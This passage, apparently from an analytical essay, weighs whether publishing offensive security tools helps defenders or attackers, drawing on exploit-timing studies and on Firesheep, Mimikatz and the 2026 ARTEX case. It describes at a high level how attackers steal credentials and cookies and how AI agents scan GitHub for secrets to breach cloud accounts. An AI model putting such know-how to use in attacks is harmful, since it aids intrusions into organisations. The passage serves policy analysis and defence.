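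If Fussell is right, the effect on premise 3 is mixed. An attacker who can get a model to build a working attack from a description has less need of a published tool, so publishing the tool does less counterfactual harm and publishing the description does more. Fang and colleagues' compromise was to explain the method but withhold the detailed steps. This worked partly because it was difficult to work out the steps from the method, so it offers less protection once a model can do that.

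The same models also help defenders. A small company's administrator might ask one to turn a description into a safe test, which weakens the claim that defenders need other people's working attacks. So Fussell's argument is a reason to consider earlier whether to publish a technique at all, more than a reason to stop publishing tools. This is close to his own conclusion that the newest work will move into private groups. He accepts that the foundational material is already public, so secrecy would do little about attacks that use familiar methods.

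The time defenders take to install a fix matters as much as the time attackers take to build an attack. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a published description into a working attack and the hospital needs 20 to install the fix, so it finishes ten days before they do. If a model cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, the hospital is exposed for 15 days. If the model also helps the hospital finish in 8 days, the exposure falls to 3. An organisation that never installs the fix is exposed either way, and the model only exposes it 25 days sooner and to more potential attackers.

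### Do defenders fix things faster than attackers do harm?

Bejtlich described two sequences, both of which begin with an organisation setting up insecure systems and researchers publishing tools that can exploit them. In one, penetration testers use the tools on the organisation, and it fixes what they find. In the other, intruders use them first, and the organisation has to respond to a break-in, if it notices. He accepted that the first sequence happens regularly, but disagreed with the toolmakers about the balance between the two. In the exchanges of 2019 and 2020, both sides gave examples, but neither gave a count of either sequence. There is separate evidence on what happened after particular releases.

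Premise 4 is most plausible when one defender's work protects many others. Someone who writes a detection rule for Empire can share it with every customer of a security product. A publisher can speed this up by preparing the defence in advance. Elastic's *Why we release our security research* says the company disclosed a defence alongside each attack technique it published, and considered what resources attackers would need, to avoid releasing tools for the easiest targets. Bejtlich thought it pointless to ask toolmakers for secrecy, but asked them to release detection and mitigation advice with their tools.

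Schneier's *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* describes Jason Healey's effort to combine security statistics that companies and the FBI already publish. Healey found substantial improvements in several areas, including software vulnerabilities, but not yet in the consequences of attacks, which matter most to the argument. These findings suggest that defenders learn as a group, but they don't show how much published attack tools contributed.

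Against this, Bejtlich argued that only a small minority of organisations can learn anything from an attack tool. He called them the "security one percent", defined in Bejtlich (2020) as those with the staff, processes and technology for a fairly robust programme, especially the ability to detect and respond to intruders. In a comment on the newsletter Venture in Security, he wrote that offensive tools benefit only this group and are therefore "net negative" for everyone taken together. The one percent is a rough estimate, not a measured share. But Miessler illustrates the concern with a figure from a 2018 study by the research firm Gartner, which found that 35% of organisations with a chief information officer had no cybersecurity staff.

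Defenders may not install a fix even when a good one exists. On his blog, Bejtlich quoted a Rapid7 scan that began on 24 March 2020 and looked for a serious flaw in Microsoft Exchange, a program for running email servers. Microsoft had already issued an update, but at least 357,629 of the 433,464 servers in the scan (82.5%) were still vulnerable. More than 31,000 servers running an older version had received no updates since 2012. Publishing an exploit did not cause this neglect, but the scan shows how many servers an attacker could target if someone published a reliable tool. It does not show how many were attacked.

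One participant in the Empire quarrel said that even his organisation, which had million-dollar budgets and a dozen full-time detection engineers and analysts, had difficulty keeping up. He asked how this arms race helped companies outside the Fortune 500. According to the podcast notes, though, he later found it hard to see releasing tools as a net negative.

The best reply to Bejtlich is that a small company's anti-virus provider or cloud host can learn from the tools on its behalf. According to a summary in G5 Cybersecurity's *Digital Offense Capabilities Are Currently Net Negative for the Security Ecosystem*, Bejtlich concedes in a later post that vendors may have the strongest case for using offensive work to improve defence at scale. Vendors can help companies whose products update automatically this way, but they can do much less for someone running an old email server that nobody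 maintains.

Miessler's position depended on whether people can learn from a tool. Where they can, he leaned heavily towards more publication. He was willing to discuss controls if a tool was so good that no defence would work, or if so few people had security staff that the lessons would go unused. He suspected that the two sides were confusing these situations. An organisation with no one to install defences needs staff rather than a better-designed defence, but hiring more staff would not help against an attack that nobody can stop.

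The word "faster" in the premise obscures this difference between organisations. The most alert defenders may fix a new flaw before nearly any attacker exploits it, while thousands of others never fix it. Total harm depends on both groups. If attackers move from the first group to the second, the alert organisations become safer without a comparable fall in total harm.

Forecasts about AI don't settle whether the premise will hold in future. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four expected effects and concludes that no single answer covers the whole field. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a think-tank report, predicts that the advantage will vary by tool and depend on choices about development and deployment. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably takes over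 tasks that overwhelm defenders and if defenders can keep up with faster discovery of flaws.

That second condition looks demanding. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, expects that in the near term AI may bring back incidents driven by widespread vulnerabilities rather than deceptive intrusions. Few hospitals could cut off their internet access for a week while they patched. Healey recalls that the investment bank where he worked did so when the SQL Slammer worm crippled parts of the internet in January 2003.

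### When publication helps attackers or defenders

The people arguing over Empire mostly drew on experience in their own field. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked what would have to be true in any field for publication to improve security. They had noticed AI researchers using computer security as a precedent. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a model that could write convincing text, because it feared misuse. Critics pointed to computer security to argue for release. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first said such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he acknowledged the dangers and said that researchers needed access to the tools to guard against them, as in information security.

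Shevlane and Dafoe replied that this depends on facts about the technology and the people using it. Their framework separates what publication does for attackers from what it does for defenders. The factors match the four premises fairly closely:

| Factor | What one has to find out | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' counterfactual possession | Would attackers discover the knowledge themselves or get it from each other? | 3 |
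| Attackers' capacity to absorb and apply it | Can they understand it, and does it contain all they need? | 3 and 4 |
| Defenders' counterfactual possession | Would defenders have known about the problem anyway? | 1 and 2 |
| Defenders' capacity to absorb and apply it | Can they make use of what they receive? | 1 and 4 |
| Resources for finding solutions | How many more people will work on a defence after publication? | 4 |
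| Availability of solutions | Can a small change remove the weakness, or is it fundamental? | 4 |
| Cost of spreading solutions | Can one organisation apply the fix for everyone? | 4 |

Most of the factors on the defenders' side bear on premise 4, which suggests that "defenders fix things faster" combines several claims. A field can have many people looking for a fix when none exists, or an excellent fix that few people install.

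Shevlane and Dafoe also describe a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply it but not to have discovered it themselves. Serper was mainly talking about groups above this zone, while Bejtlich was worried about the criminals inside it, so both could be right about the attackers they had in mind.

The form of a publication changes who is in the zone. A ready-made exploit can bring in "script kiddies", attackers who run other people's code with little idea of how it works. A paper explaining a deep insight may matter more to skilled people who had nearly reached it themselves. Fussell's argument applies here too, since AI lets less capable attackers use a written description. If models also become good at discovering techniques on their own, fewer of the most skilled attackers in the zone will need the publication.

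The framework rules out a popular excuse researchers sometimes give, that publishing does no harm because another group is about to publish the same thing. The excuse is strong when the other group has already published. For example, TrustedSec, the security firm run by podcast guest Dave Kennedy, released a proof of concept for a serious flaw after a group in India had already done so. But if every group reasons this way in advance, each can blame the others for a release that none of them had to make. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

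There is a reasonable case for disclosing a software flaw once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can distribute it. Attackers may also find the flaw on their own. The case for publishing a tool like Empire is weaker because it doesn't rely on a single flaw that a vendor could remove, so each organisation depends on its own monitoring or a monitoring product.

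Shevlane and Dafoe give a closer example from outside computing. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He could offer no simple, complete remedy except replacing the locks with ones that had no master key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Each building would have needed its own new locks, much as each organisation has to maintain its own defences against a tool like Empire.

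They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does net harm to security in a significant share of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Their examples mostly concern AI used to deceive people, as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. Nobody can patch people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. Detection may not solve the problem either, since attackers can adapt their output to escape it.

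A jailbreak library attacks a model, so this conclusion does not automatically cover it, but the same factors apply. A fix is easy to distribute for a hosted model and hard to distribute for an open-weight one, and in both cases a small change may not remove the weakness.

### Effects matter more than the number of defenders

The four premises concern what defenders need, how they get it, what attackers would have otherwise, and how quickly each side acts. They do not include the claim that most of a tool's users are defenders, so the conclusion could hold for a tool with mostly criminal users or fail for one with mostly honest users.

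In one hypothetical case, a hundred criminals download a new tool, but each already had an equivalent. The only honest user works for an anti-virus company and writes a detection rule that protects millions of computers, so publishing the tool probably lowered total harm. In a second case, ninety-nine penetration testers learn nothing from a tool that they couldn't have learned from an old one, but one gang that could never have built it uses it to shut down several hospitals, and total harm rises.

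The mix of users matters because additional criminals increase the harm from publication if they lacked an equivalent tool, and additional defenders increase the benefit if they fix something because of it. A high proportion of criminals among the known users suggests that the benefits may be small, but it does not measure how much harm each user caused or prevented.

The labels can be awkward. Scriptjunkie's outline mentions people who used public techniques to break into companies that sold surveillance software and exposed the companies' dealings with human rights abusers. They had no permission, so nobody would call their work penetration testing, but some of it may have protected people. The publisher's intentions don't decide the matter either. Caudill argues from utilitarianism, which judges an action by how much good it produces, that a researcher's motive for releasing a tool is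 irrelevant. By that standard, the Cult of the Dead Cow's contempt for Microsoft is irrelevant to judging Back Orifice.

Caudill's experience also shows that the effects of publishing are hard to judge, even for the person who publishes. He once explained in full how to break the flawed encryption in a piece of ransomware. His article could help victims recover their data and teach other programmers to avoid the same mistakes, but it could also help the criminals fix the flaws. He expected more good than harm when he published it, but two years later he was still not sure he had been right.

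## What followed when security tools were published

Researchers who have studied many tools have more evidence than Caudill had about his one article, and most of it concerns harm. They have found published tools in the malware of criminal gangs and state hacking groups, and they have compared the timing of attacks with the release of exploit code. There is much less evidence of benefit, and it is hard to tell from either kind of evidence what attackers would have done if nobody had published anything.

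### Published tools inside malware

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security firm Intezer, collected data on free attack tools because, as he wrote in *Advanced Pasta Threat* (2020), very little evidence supported either side of the debate over them. His method, described in *The OST map*, the abstract of his conference talk, relied on programmers' habit of copying code. He compiled leading open-source attack tools, turning the source code into the instructions a computer runs. He did this with many different settings, because the same source can produce slightly different instructions each time. Then he searched for the resulting patterns in a database of millions of malware samples. If a gang's malware contained one of these patterns, the gang had probably copied the tool, even if it had deleted every name and message that would reveal the copying.

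The Daily Swig (2020), a security news site that interviewed him, reported that he checked 80 projects this way and added 29 script-based tools from other companies' reports. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gave the total as 129. Both described wide use by attackers ranging from low-level gangs to government groups. Attackers most often copied memory injection libraries, which run code inside another program's memory, and remote access tools, which control a computer from a distance. Empire, which Bejtlich had objected to a year earlier, was among the three leading remote access tools.

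Few attacker groups had adopted published programs for stealing credentials, and Litvak believed this was because underground forums already offered better ones. Mimikatz was the main exception, though Litvak classed it as a tool for lateral movement (getting from one compromised machine to the next). Premise 3 of the defender-benefit argument therefore looks sound for credential-stealing programs, since attackers did have equivalent means.

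Attackers also rarely used tools that took a deep understanding to operate, even capable ones. Litvak therefore advised researchers to make their releases more complicated, or at least to include odd values that defenders could recognise. For example, Mimikatz can forge a ticket that proves a user's identity on a Windows network, and the ticket's default lifetime of ten years is highly unusual. But complexity would also deter defenders with little support, such as a school's only administrator. Litvak gave this advice in 2020, before attackers could ask a language model to explain code they didn't understand.

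Litvak sorted the groups that reused tools into three tiers. The lowest tier copied code with little idea of how it worked and often forgot to remove incriminating text. Ordinary cybercriminals adapted tools to fit software they already had. The most sophisticated groups, often working for governments, used public tools sparingly and for particular reasons. A group called Turla had been breaking in with Metasploit for two years, and if an attempt failed, investigators found only traces of a program that anyone could have used. Serper had argued that the best groups would build their own tools if they lacked Empire. Turla could presumably have done so, but its own tools would not have hidden its identity in this way.

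A separate article, *Using YARA Rules to Turn Open Source Against Malware* (Litvak, 2020), reported that references to open-source attack tools in thousands of security companies' reports had risen steadily since 2015. Some of the rise may reflect more reporting or better recognition of the tools. Litvak's map starts from public tools, so it can't show how much malware developers wrote from scratch. It also counts groups and tools, so it doesn't measure how many victims each tool produced or which attacks would have failed without it.

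The same copying also helped defenders. Intezer wrote detection rules for the instructions in a memory injection library called MemoryModule, and in June 2020 it used them to find tools of the North Korean group Lazarus that hardly any security product had detected. This benefit of publication is peculiar because the rules caught Lazarus through code it had taken from the public library. Without the library, Lazarus might have written something harder to detect, though doing so might have taken months.

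### Tracing a tool from publication to crime

*Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States*, by Hilt and Zahravi of the security company Trend Micro, lists 15 open-source tools that state-linked groups have used, including Empire, Metasploit, Sliver and Mimikatz. It describes attackers running a whole tool unchanged, building on parts of it, or reading the code to learn a technique.

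One of their examples shows how hard it can be to say which publication did the damage. Elastic, the company that says it releases a defence with each technique, had published only an article about a way to weaken anti-virus products on Windows. Somebody else implemented the idea as a proof of concept and put the code online. A suspected Russian group then modified that code to silently disable Microsoft's anti-virus program in an operation to steal data from people in the cryptocurrency industry.

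Dates are better evidence that attackers copied a published technique when the technique is new. At Black Hat Europe in December 2017, two researchers presented a way to run malicious code disguised as a legitimate Windows program. Versions of it soon appeared on GitHub, and by April 2018 investigators at Kaspersky had found it in ransomware called SynAck. Four months is a short time for criminals to have reached the same idea independently, though they might have. A tool for running Linux programs without saving them to disk circulated on Twitter in November 2021, but the first public report of an attack with it came in July 2023. Defenders had about twenty months to prepare, yet attackers still used it in nearly 200 instances to mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines.

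Hilt and Zahravi also counted GitHub repositories for tools that evade security software, disguise code or load malware, and found 96 for 2012 and 1,345 for 2023. GitHub itself grew enormously over the same years, and most of the projects may never have been used to harm anyone. The two researchers also searched four categories for tools worth investigating and found 1,949 candidates, which they narrowed to 72 by checking popularity, having a language model read the descriptions, and looking for discussion in criminal forums.

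Counts of the servers used to control infected machines measure actual use more closely. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, identified more than 10,000 in 2020. According to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*, 1,122 ran Metasploit and 1,441 ran Cobalt Strike, together about a quarter of the total. Cobalt Strike was never free, so its misuse is weak evidence against open publication in particular. Some of the servers counted may also have been harmless, because a server run by a hired tester can look much like one run by a gang.

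Criminals have continued to abuse newer tools. AdaptixC2 is a free control tool that its makers market to security professionals. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the firm Silent Push first saw criminals abusing it in August 2025, alongside malware strongly associated with Russian ransomware gangs. MITRE ATT&CK's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020, last revised May 2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, now includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems in which the intruders used publicly available tools. The catalogue collects reported cases, so it can show that the practice persists but not how common it is.

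### Published exploits and the timing of attacks

Researchers can measure the effects of exploits more precisely than those of tools like Empire, because each exploit attacks a particular flaw and most known flaws appear in the CVE list, a public register. For each flaw, they can record when it entered the list, when the vendor issued a patch, when someone published exploit code, and when security sensors first detected an attack.

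The largest set of such figures comes from the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction*, a series of reports commissioned by Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding what to patch first. The seventh volume covers almost 60,000 flaws listed from 2017 to 2020. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of them, sensors had detected attacks on 3.7%, and 1.3% had both. So sensors had detected attacks on about 20% of the flaws with public code and under 3% of the rest. An earlier volume gave a similar ratio of seven to one.

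The analysts found public exploit code for only about a third of the flaws that attackers used. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) makes the same point with newer data, describing public code and exploitation as "only loosely linked", since many published exploits never appear in attacks and many attacks use code that nobody publishes. These findings give Premise 3 some support, because attackers often manage without a public exploit.

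Among the flaws that attackers did use, those with public code drew nearly 15 times as much detected activity as those without, and the activity reached six times as many organisations. Because some flaws are so easy to exploit that nobody needs code, the analysts repeated the comparison for flaws that let an attacker run commands on a machine remotely. For these, the ratio was nearly 30 to one.

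Cyentia also examined whether it matters if exploit code appears before the patch. The sixth volume covered 473 flaws listed in 2019 that attackers had used by mid-2020. When code came out before the patch, attacks spread an average of 47 days sooner. In the seventh volume, which covered more flaws over a longer period, the difference was 98 days. The analysts then tested two ways early release might still help defenders.

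In scans of nearly 500 organisations, flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch took longer to fix, averaging 63 days in the first year against 53 days for the others. Early code might help security companies write detection rules that reveal attacks already under way. If so, detections should have jumped as soon as a rule arrived. Sensors found attacks on 17% of the flaws on the first day a rule was active, but less than 0.2% of all recorded activity fell on that day. Detection rules also tended to appear later when the exploit came first. The analysts suspected that early release disrupts coordination between researchers, vendors and security companies.

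They concluded that releasing exploits before patches helps attackers more than defenders, and suggested that the same might be true of releasing them at all. The first claim is much better supported. The 47-day and 98-day figures compare early publication with later publication, so they are not evidence about what would happen if the code stayed private. The figures do support Moore's habit of waiting for a patch. Cyentia recommended leaving more time between the patch and the exploit, since organisations are still installing patches long after vendors issue them.

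### Why the correlation may mislead

Researchers who want to help testers, or to become known, write exploits for flaws in widely used software that give an attacker a lot of control. Criminals like the same flaws for much the same reasons. Sometimes researchers write the code because criminals are already using the flaw. In the sixth volume's data, sensors recorded 21% of the first attacks before any exploit code was public.

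Suppose attackers try 100 attractive flaws 1,000 times each and 100 obscure flaws 10 times each, and published code has no effect on these numbers. Researchers write exploits for 80 of the attractive flaws and 20 of the obscure ones. The flaws with code will then average 802 attempts and those without will average 208, so code appears to multiply attacks almost fourfold. If researchers' choices matched the attackers' more closely, with code for 95 attractive flaws and only 5 obscure ones, the ratio would be about 16 to one.

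This invented example shows that selection alone could produce a ratio like Cyentia's, but only if exploit writers and attackers agreed very closely on which flaws were worth their time. It seems more likely that selection and a real effect of the code both contribute to the difference, though the comparison can't separate them. The analysts' claim to have ruled out every other explanation for the 98-day shift is too strong, because they tested only the two defensive explanations above. They did not test whether the flaws whose code came out early were already more attractive to attackers, or belonged to vendors who were slow to patch anything.

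They were more cautious in the sixth volume. Exploit code tended to appear around the time a patch was released, and they thought this was probably because people realised at the same time that the flaw was important, not because one event caused the other. But they thought the increase in attacks after code was released suggested a causal link.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses past attacks to estimate the chance that someone will exploit a given flaw within 30 days. Public exploit code is one of the signals in its model. The estimates help administrators decide which patches to install first, but they don't show whether publishing exploit code causes attacks. The code would be just as useful a signal if exploit writers chose flaws that criminals were going to attack anyway, so a researcher can't use the system's accuracy to decide whether to publish.

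Studies that follow the same flaw over time avoid part of this problem. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarises work by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras, who examined records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had secretly used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. Disclosure didn't change how attractive each flaw was, so attractiveness can't explain the jump. The few groups who knew about a flaw had used it sparingly, and after disclosure many others began using it. This fits Bejtlich's complaint that publication gives many attackers the methods of a few capable groups. But a description, a patch, press attention and exploit code often arrive within days of each other, and the study can't show which of them mattered most.

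A patch alone can set off attacks, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2006 that both disclosure and patch release made attacks more frequent in the short run. In 2015, Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham compared flaws that researchers had disclosed fully and publicly with flaws disclosed through limited channels. Full disclosure brought attacks forward and spread them to more targets, but did not change the total number of attacks. This result is less alarming than Cyentia's, but the two are hard to compare directly because Mitra and Ransbotham studied the disclosure of information and Cyentia studied the presence of working code. If their result holds more widely, the main harm of publication is that defenders lose time, which matters most to organisations that would have patched in the time lost.

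The dates are uncertain because nobody announces when they finish a private exploit, and sensors detect only attacks they have rules for. *Expected Exploitability* (2021) had to estimate when working exploits first existed from indirect traces, such as the day one appeared in Metasploit or the day someone uploaded an exploit file to a malware-checking service. The average delay can also differ greatly from the typical one. Allen Householder and colleagues looked at 75,807 listed flaws, of which 3,164 had public exploit code. Half of the exploits appeared within two days of the starting date, but the mean was 91 days because a minority took far longer.

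Published code can't explain attacks that began before a flaw was publicly known. Casey Charrier and Robert Weiner tracked 138 flaws that became public in 2023 and that attackers had used. They found that 97 of them, or 70%, were zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before they became public. The sample includes only flaws known to have been used, and the figure doesn't measure how many more attackers used them later. It does suggest that, for the flaws that matter most to skilled groups, withholding exploits would often fail to prevent the first attacks.

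### How much defenders gained

Researchers have measured the harm from published tools far more than the benefit, partly because attacks leave evidence. Sensors log them, investigators write them up, and security companies have a commercial interest in counting them. When a hospital fixes a weakness after a penetration test, there is no record of the break-in that the fix prevented, and the tester's contract usually forbids her from discussing the test.

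Mario Silic, an information systems researcher, studied the question through practitioners in *Dual-use open source security software in organizations* (*Computers & Security*, 2013). Practitioners' accounts are good evidence for premise 1, because testers know whether they could do their jobs without public tools. They are weaker evidence for premise 4, because a tester may never learn whether the client fixed the problems she found.

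Testing also doesn't guarantee improvement. Hilt and Zahravi cite the detection specialist Florian Roth, who criticised exercises in which the red team breaks in, everyone admires how it was done, and the organisation gets no better at noticing the next intruder. If many exercises go this way, counting penetration tests would overstate the benefit of the tools. The benefit depends on how many weaknesses organisations fixed that they would have left open without the public tools.

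Cyentia's tests of faster patching and faster detection are therefore unusual, because they looked for a benefit directly. Both results weighed against early release. The tests do not cover the hospital's appointments server, for which a patch had existed for a year, or Intezer's use of copied code to find Lazarus, or a student who learned the trade on free software. After mapping the harm, Litvak told The Daily Swig that hard data on the benefits was still missing. He also said he had doubts about remote access and control tools because they give intruders nearly everything they need.

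Even a well-funded team would find it difficult to measure the value of publishing attack tools by experiment. Researchers could offer free security testing to some hospitals and not others, then compare later break-ins, but that would measure the value of testing, much of which testers might provide with private or licensed tools. To measure the value of publication, they would need a group of defenders and attackers without access to Metasploit, which nobody can arrange once the software is public. The remaining evidence is the histories of particular tools, where the order of events sometimes shows a benefit.

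### Firesheep

Eric Butler, a software developer in Seattle, released Firesheep at the ToorCon hacker conference in San Diego in October 2010. At the time, Facebook, Twitter and many other sites encrypted logins but left most later traffic unencrypted. To avoid asking for the password on every page, a site gave the user's browser a cookie, a short piece of text that the browser sent back with each request. Anyone on the same open wireless network could read the cookie and use it to impersonate the user.

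Security specialists already knew this. In 2007 Robert Graham, who ran a small security company, had demonstrated programs that carried out the same attack, but the big sites had changed little. Butler put the attack into a Firefox add-on that showed the names and photographs of people logged in nearby and let its user enter an account with a double click. More than 100,000 people downloaded it in about a day.

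Microsoft offered encryption throughout a session on Hotmail the following month. Facebook offered it as an option in January 2011, and Twitter did so in March. Once a site encrypted everything by default, Firesheep no longer worked against any of its users. The site's operator could remove the weakness alone, without customers having to install anything. Few tools meet so many of Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions for publication to help defenders.

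Firesheep probably hastened the change but was not its only cause. Google had already made encryption the default for Gmail in January 2010. Facebook said when Firesheep came out that it was testing encryption, and in the weeks before Facebook's announcement there were also reports that someone was stealing Tunisian users' passwords on a national scale during the uprising there. The change was also slower than is usually suggested. Facebook did not make encryption the default for everyone until 2013, so users who never changed their settings could remain exposed for more than two years after Butler's release.

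The harm is harder to estimate. Someone whose account a stranger entered in a café might never have noticed, and there is no reliable count of such victims. Many of the people who downloaded Firesheep could not have used Graham's 2007 programs, so much of the harm they did would not have happened without Firesheep. CERT had objected to SATAN because it made known flaws easy to find, but Firesheep's ease of use also seems to have created the pressure on the companies, since Graham's programs, which were harder to use, had produced so little.

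### Mimikatz

Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, discovered that Windows kept logged-in users' passwords in memory in a form that a program could recover. Windows did this so that people could reach other services without retyping their passwords. Delpy told the magazine Wired in 2017 that he had reported the problem to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a real flaw because an intruder would already need deep control of the computer to exploit it. He released Mimikatz in May 2011.

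Microsoft's answer made sense for a single computer but not for a network. Suppose an intruder has taken over a hospital receptionist's computer while an IT worker is logged in to it to repair the printer. Mimikatz can recover the IT worker's password from memory. The same password may open the appointments server, the backup system and several hundred other computers, so the intruder can reach them all without exploiting another flaw.

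Attackers adopted Mimikatz quickly. In 2011 intruders used it against DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers rely on to identify websites. DigiNotar went bankrupt soon afterwards. In June 2017 the destructive program NotPetya, which the US and British governments attributed to the Russian military, spread through company networks partly by using code derived from Mimikatz. Hilt and Zahravi list Mimikatz among the tools of several state-linked groups, and Litvak found that it dominated its category.

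Microsoft made its main changes over several years. Windows 8.1, released in 2013, stopped keeping readable passwords in memory by default and offered extra protection for the process that handles them. A 2014 update let administrators of older versions turn off the storage of readable passwords, but on Windows 7 they had to change a setting to do so. Credential Guard came with business editions of Windows 10 in 2015, but Microsoft did not begin turning it on by default for suitable business computers until 2022. Each step first protected organisations with recent machines and attentive staff. Old servers with the original settings had the same weakness as in 2011, while the attackers' tool kept improving.

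Scriptjunkie's claim that Mimikatz prompted these protections is plausible, because they came after the program and countered the techniques it used. There would have been some pressure to add them anyway, because intruders had been stealing and reusing scrambled forms of Windows passwords since the 1990s, and other free programs for this were available before 2011. That history also means Mimikatz alone is responsible for less of the harm, though recovering the actual password so easily was a real advance for attackers.

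A gang's attack with the Ryuk ransomware shows how hard it is to isolate one tool's contribution. SC Media's *What one threat group's work tells us* describes the 15 steps that the firm Advanced Intelligence reconstructed. The gang used Mimikatz in the second and third steps and another free password-recovery program, LaZagne, in the eighth. In between, it used its own malware, Cobalt Strike, and ordinary administrative software such as Microsoft's PsExec. Without Mimikatz, the gang might have used LaZagne earlier, bought a substitute, or failed to leave the first machine. The reconstruction cannot show which of these would have happened. At the time of the attack, Mimikatz had been public for about nine years and Windows 8.1 had been out for about seven.

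## ARTEX, an AI penetration-testing tool published and withdrawn in 2026

A developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, an agentic offensive framework, on GitHub on 26 July 2026. Attackers were using it by August, which gave defenders much less time than the years Microsoft had to change Windows after Mimikatz came out. Autumn-27 withdrew ARTEX on 8 October, and in late November Microsoft named six hacking groups that had added it to their tools.

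Nearly all the evidence about ARTEX comes from companies and agencies that investigate attacks. They are well placed to see misuse but would rarely hear about an authorised test that went smoothly.

### What ARTEX automates

A user gives ARTEX a target and a goal. One model divides the goal into objectives that the software can check, according to a Microsoft analysis that Infosecurity Magazine (2026) summarised. Planner agents choose each step and worker agents carry it out. A reporter agent then writes up the attack, with instructions for repeating it. Users can add their own programs, and Shivam notes that users can watch the work on a dashboard and intervene.

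If the hospital's tester used ARTEX, it could do most of the work after she signs her contract and before she delivers her final report. The instructions for repeating an attack would also help her check whether the repair worked.

Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reported that Google's threat researchers made a similar point about this family of tools. Intruders still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems, but these tools let them exploit those weaknesses faster and in more places at once.

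Earlier developers had connected language models to attack programs. The security company Check Point examined one such tool, HexStrike AI, in September 2025. Press Portal's *Check Point unpacks Hexstrike-AI, where AI orchestration meets real-world Zero-Day exploits* (2025) explains that it presents dozens of security programs, including Nmap, as functions that a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT can call, so the operator no longer has to run each program and interpret its output. Villager, from the same year, worked in much the same way. Autumn-27 had also written ScopeSentry, a popular Chinese program for finding an organisation's internet-facing systems and their weaknesses. Censys, a company that scans the internet, described ARTEX as a layer of AI agents on top of that work.

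### Seventy-four days on GitHub

Autumn-27 described the purpose of ARTEX in two ways. The project's GitHub page limited it to personal learning, code research and local technical checks, and warned against testing real online systems with it, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026). In October, Autumn-27 said the aim had been to help enterprises test their security. A hired tester attacking the hospital's live server would fit the second description but violate the first. Neither description did much to limit what a stranger could do with the code after downloading it.

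Programmers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in code they publish. Microsoft said that unnamed attackers had used ARTEX since August to search GitHub for these secrets and had then used the working ones to enter companies' cloud accounts. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reported that in one case an agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes. The security company GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets on public GitHub in 2025.

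On 7 October, the security company CrowdStrike published the first prominent report of an attack using ARTEX. An attacker had stolen customers' data from South Korean financial firms in a campaign that began in late September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026), the attacker used ARTEX to find and exploit weaknesses in services including a loan-enquiry service for brokers at one bank and a mobile system for employees at another. Shinhan Bank reported a breach affecting 25,000 people, and Yegaram Savings Bank reported one affecting 40,000. CrowdStrike concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money.

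The attacker carelessly left folders of prompts, session histories and ARTEX settings open to the internet. Censys later said the folders had been exposed since mid-August, about three weeks after ARTEX came out and seven weeks before CrowdStrike's report, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* (2026).

Autumn-27 responded on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike published. The Standard's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* quotes a statement in which Autumn-27 cited misuse and said there would be no more updates, public versions or support. Autumn-27 opposed illegal use and accepted no responsibility for it. The GitHub page disappeared, but other users had already made more than 12,000 forks, copies of the project in their own accounts. Forking a project doesn't mean running it, but any fork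 could preserve the code.

### Attacks with the surviving copies

A week after the withdrawal, attackers broke into many organisations through ConnectWise, which sells software to firms that manage smaller companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup program had standing permission to read clients' Microsoft 365 data, and one stolen credential worked at every client that had granted this permission. Relying on a shared supplier exposed the small companies together, whereas defenders of open publication argue that suppliers can learn from attack tools on small companies' behalf.

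Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. Accounts of the damage differ. Microsoft wrote that the group had used ARTEX to try to sign in to more than 2,250 tenants (organisations' Microsoft 365 accounts). The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* (2026) notes that the news site CyberScoop quoted Microsoft as saying the group had used ARTEX "to reach" the tenants. By November the FBI was writing that the compromise had enabled access to more than 2,250 tenants.

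Huntress, a company that monitors smaller businesses for intrusions, confirmed unauthorised access at only 162 tenants. It also found nearly 1,000 accounts with sign-in attempts from the attackers' address, more than 300 of them successful, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). Microsoft said most of the targeting had failed and a successful sign-in didn't necessarily mean anyone had taken data. It did not say how many customers the group had compromised. Storm-0940 appears to have tried more than 2,250 tenants and got into at least 162.

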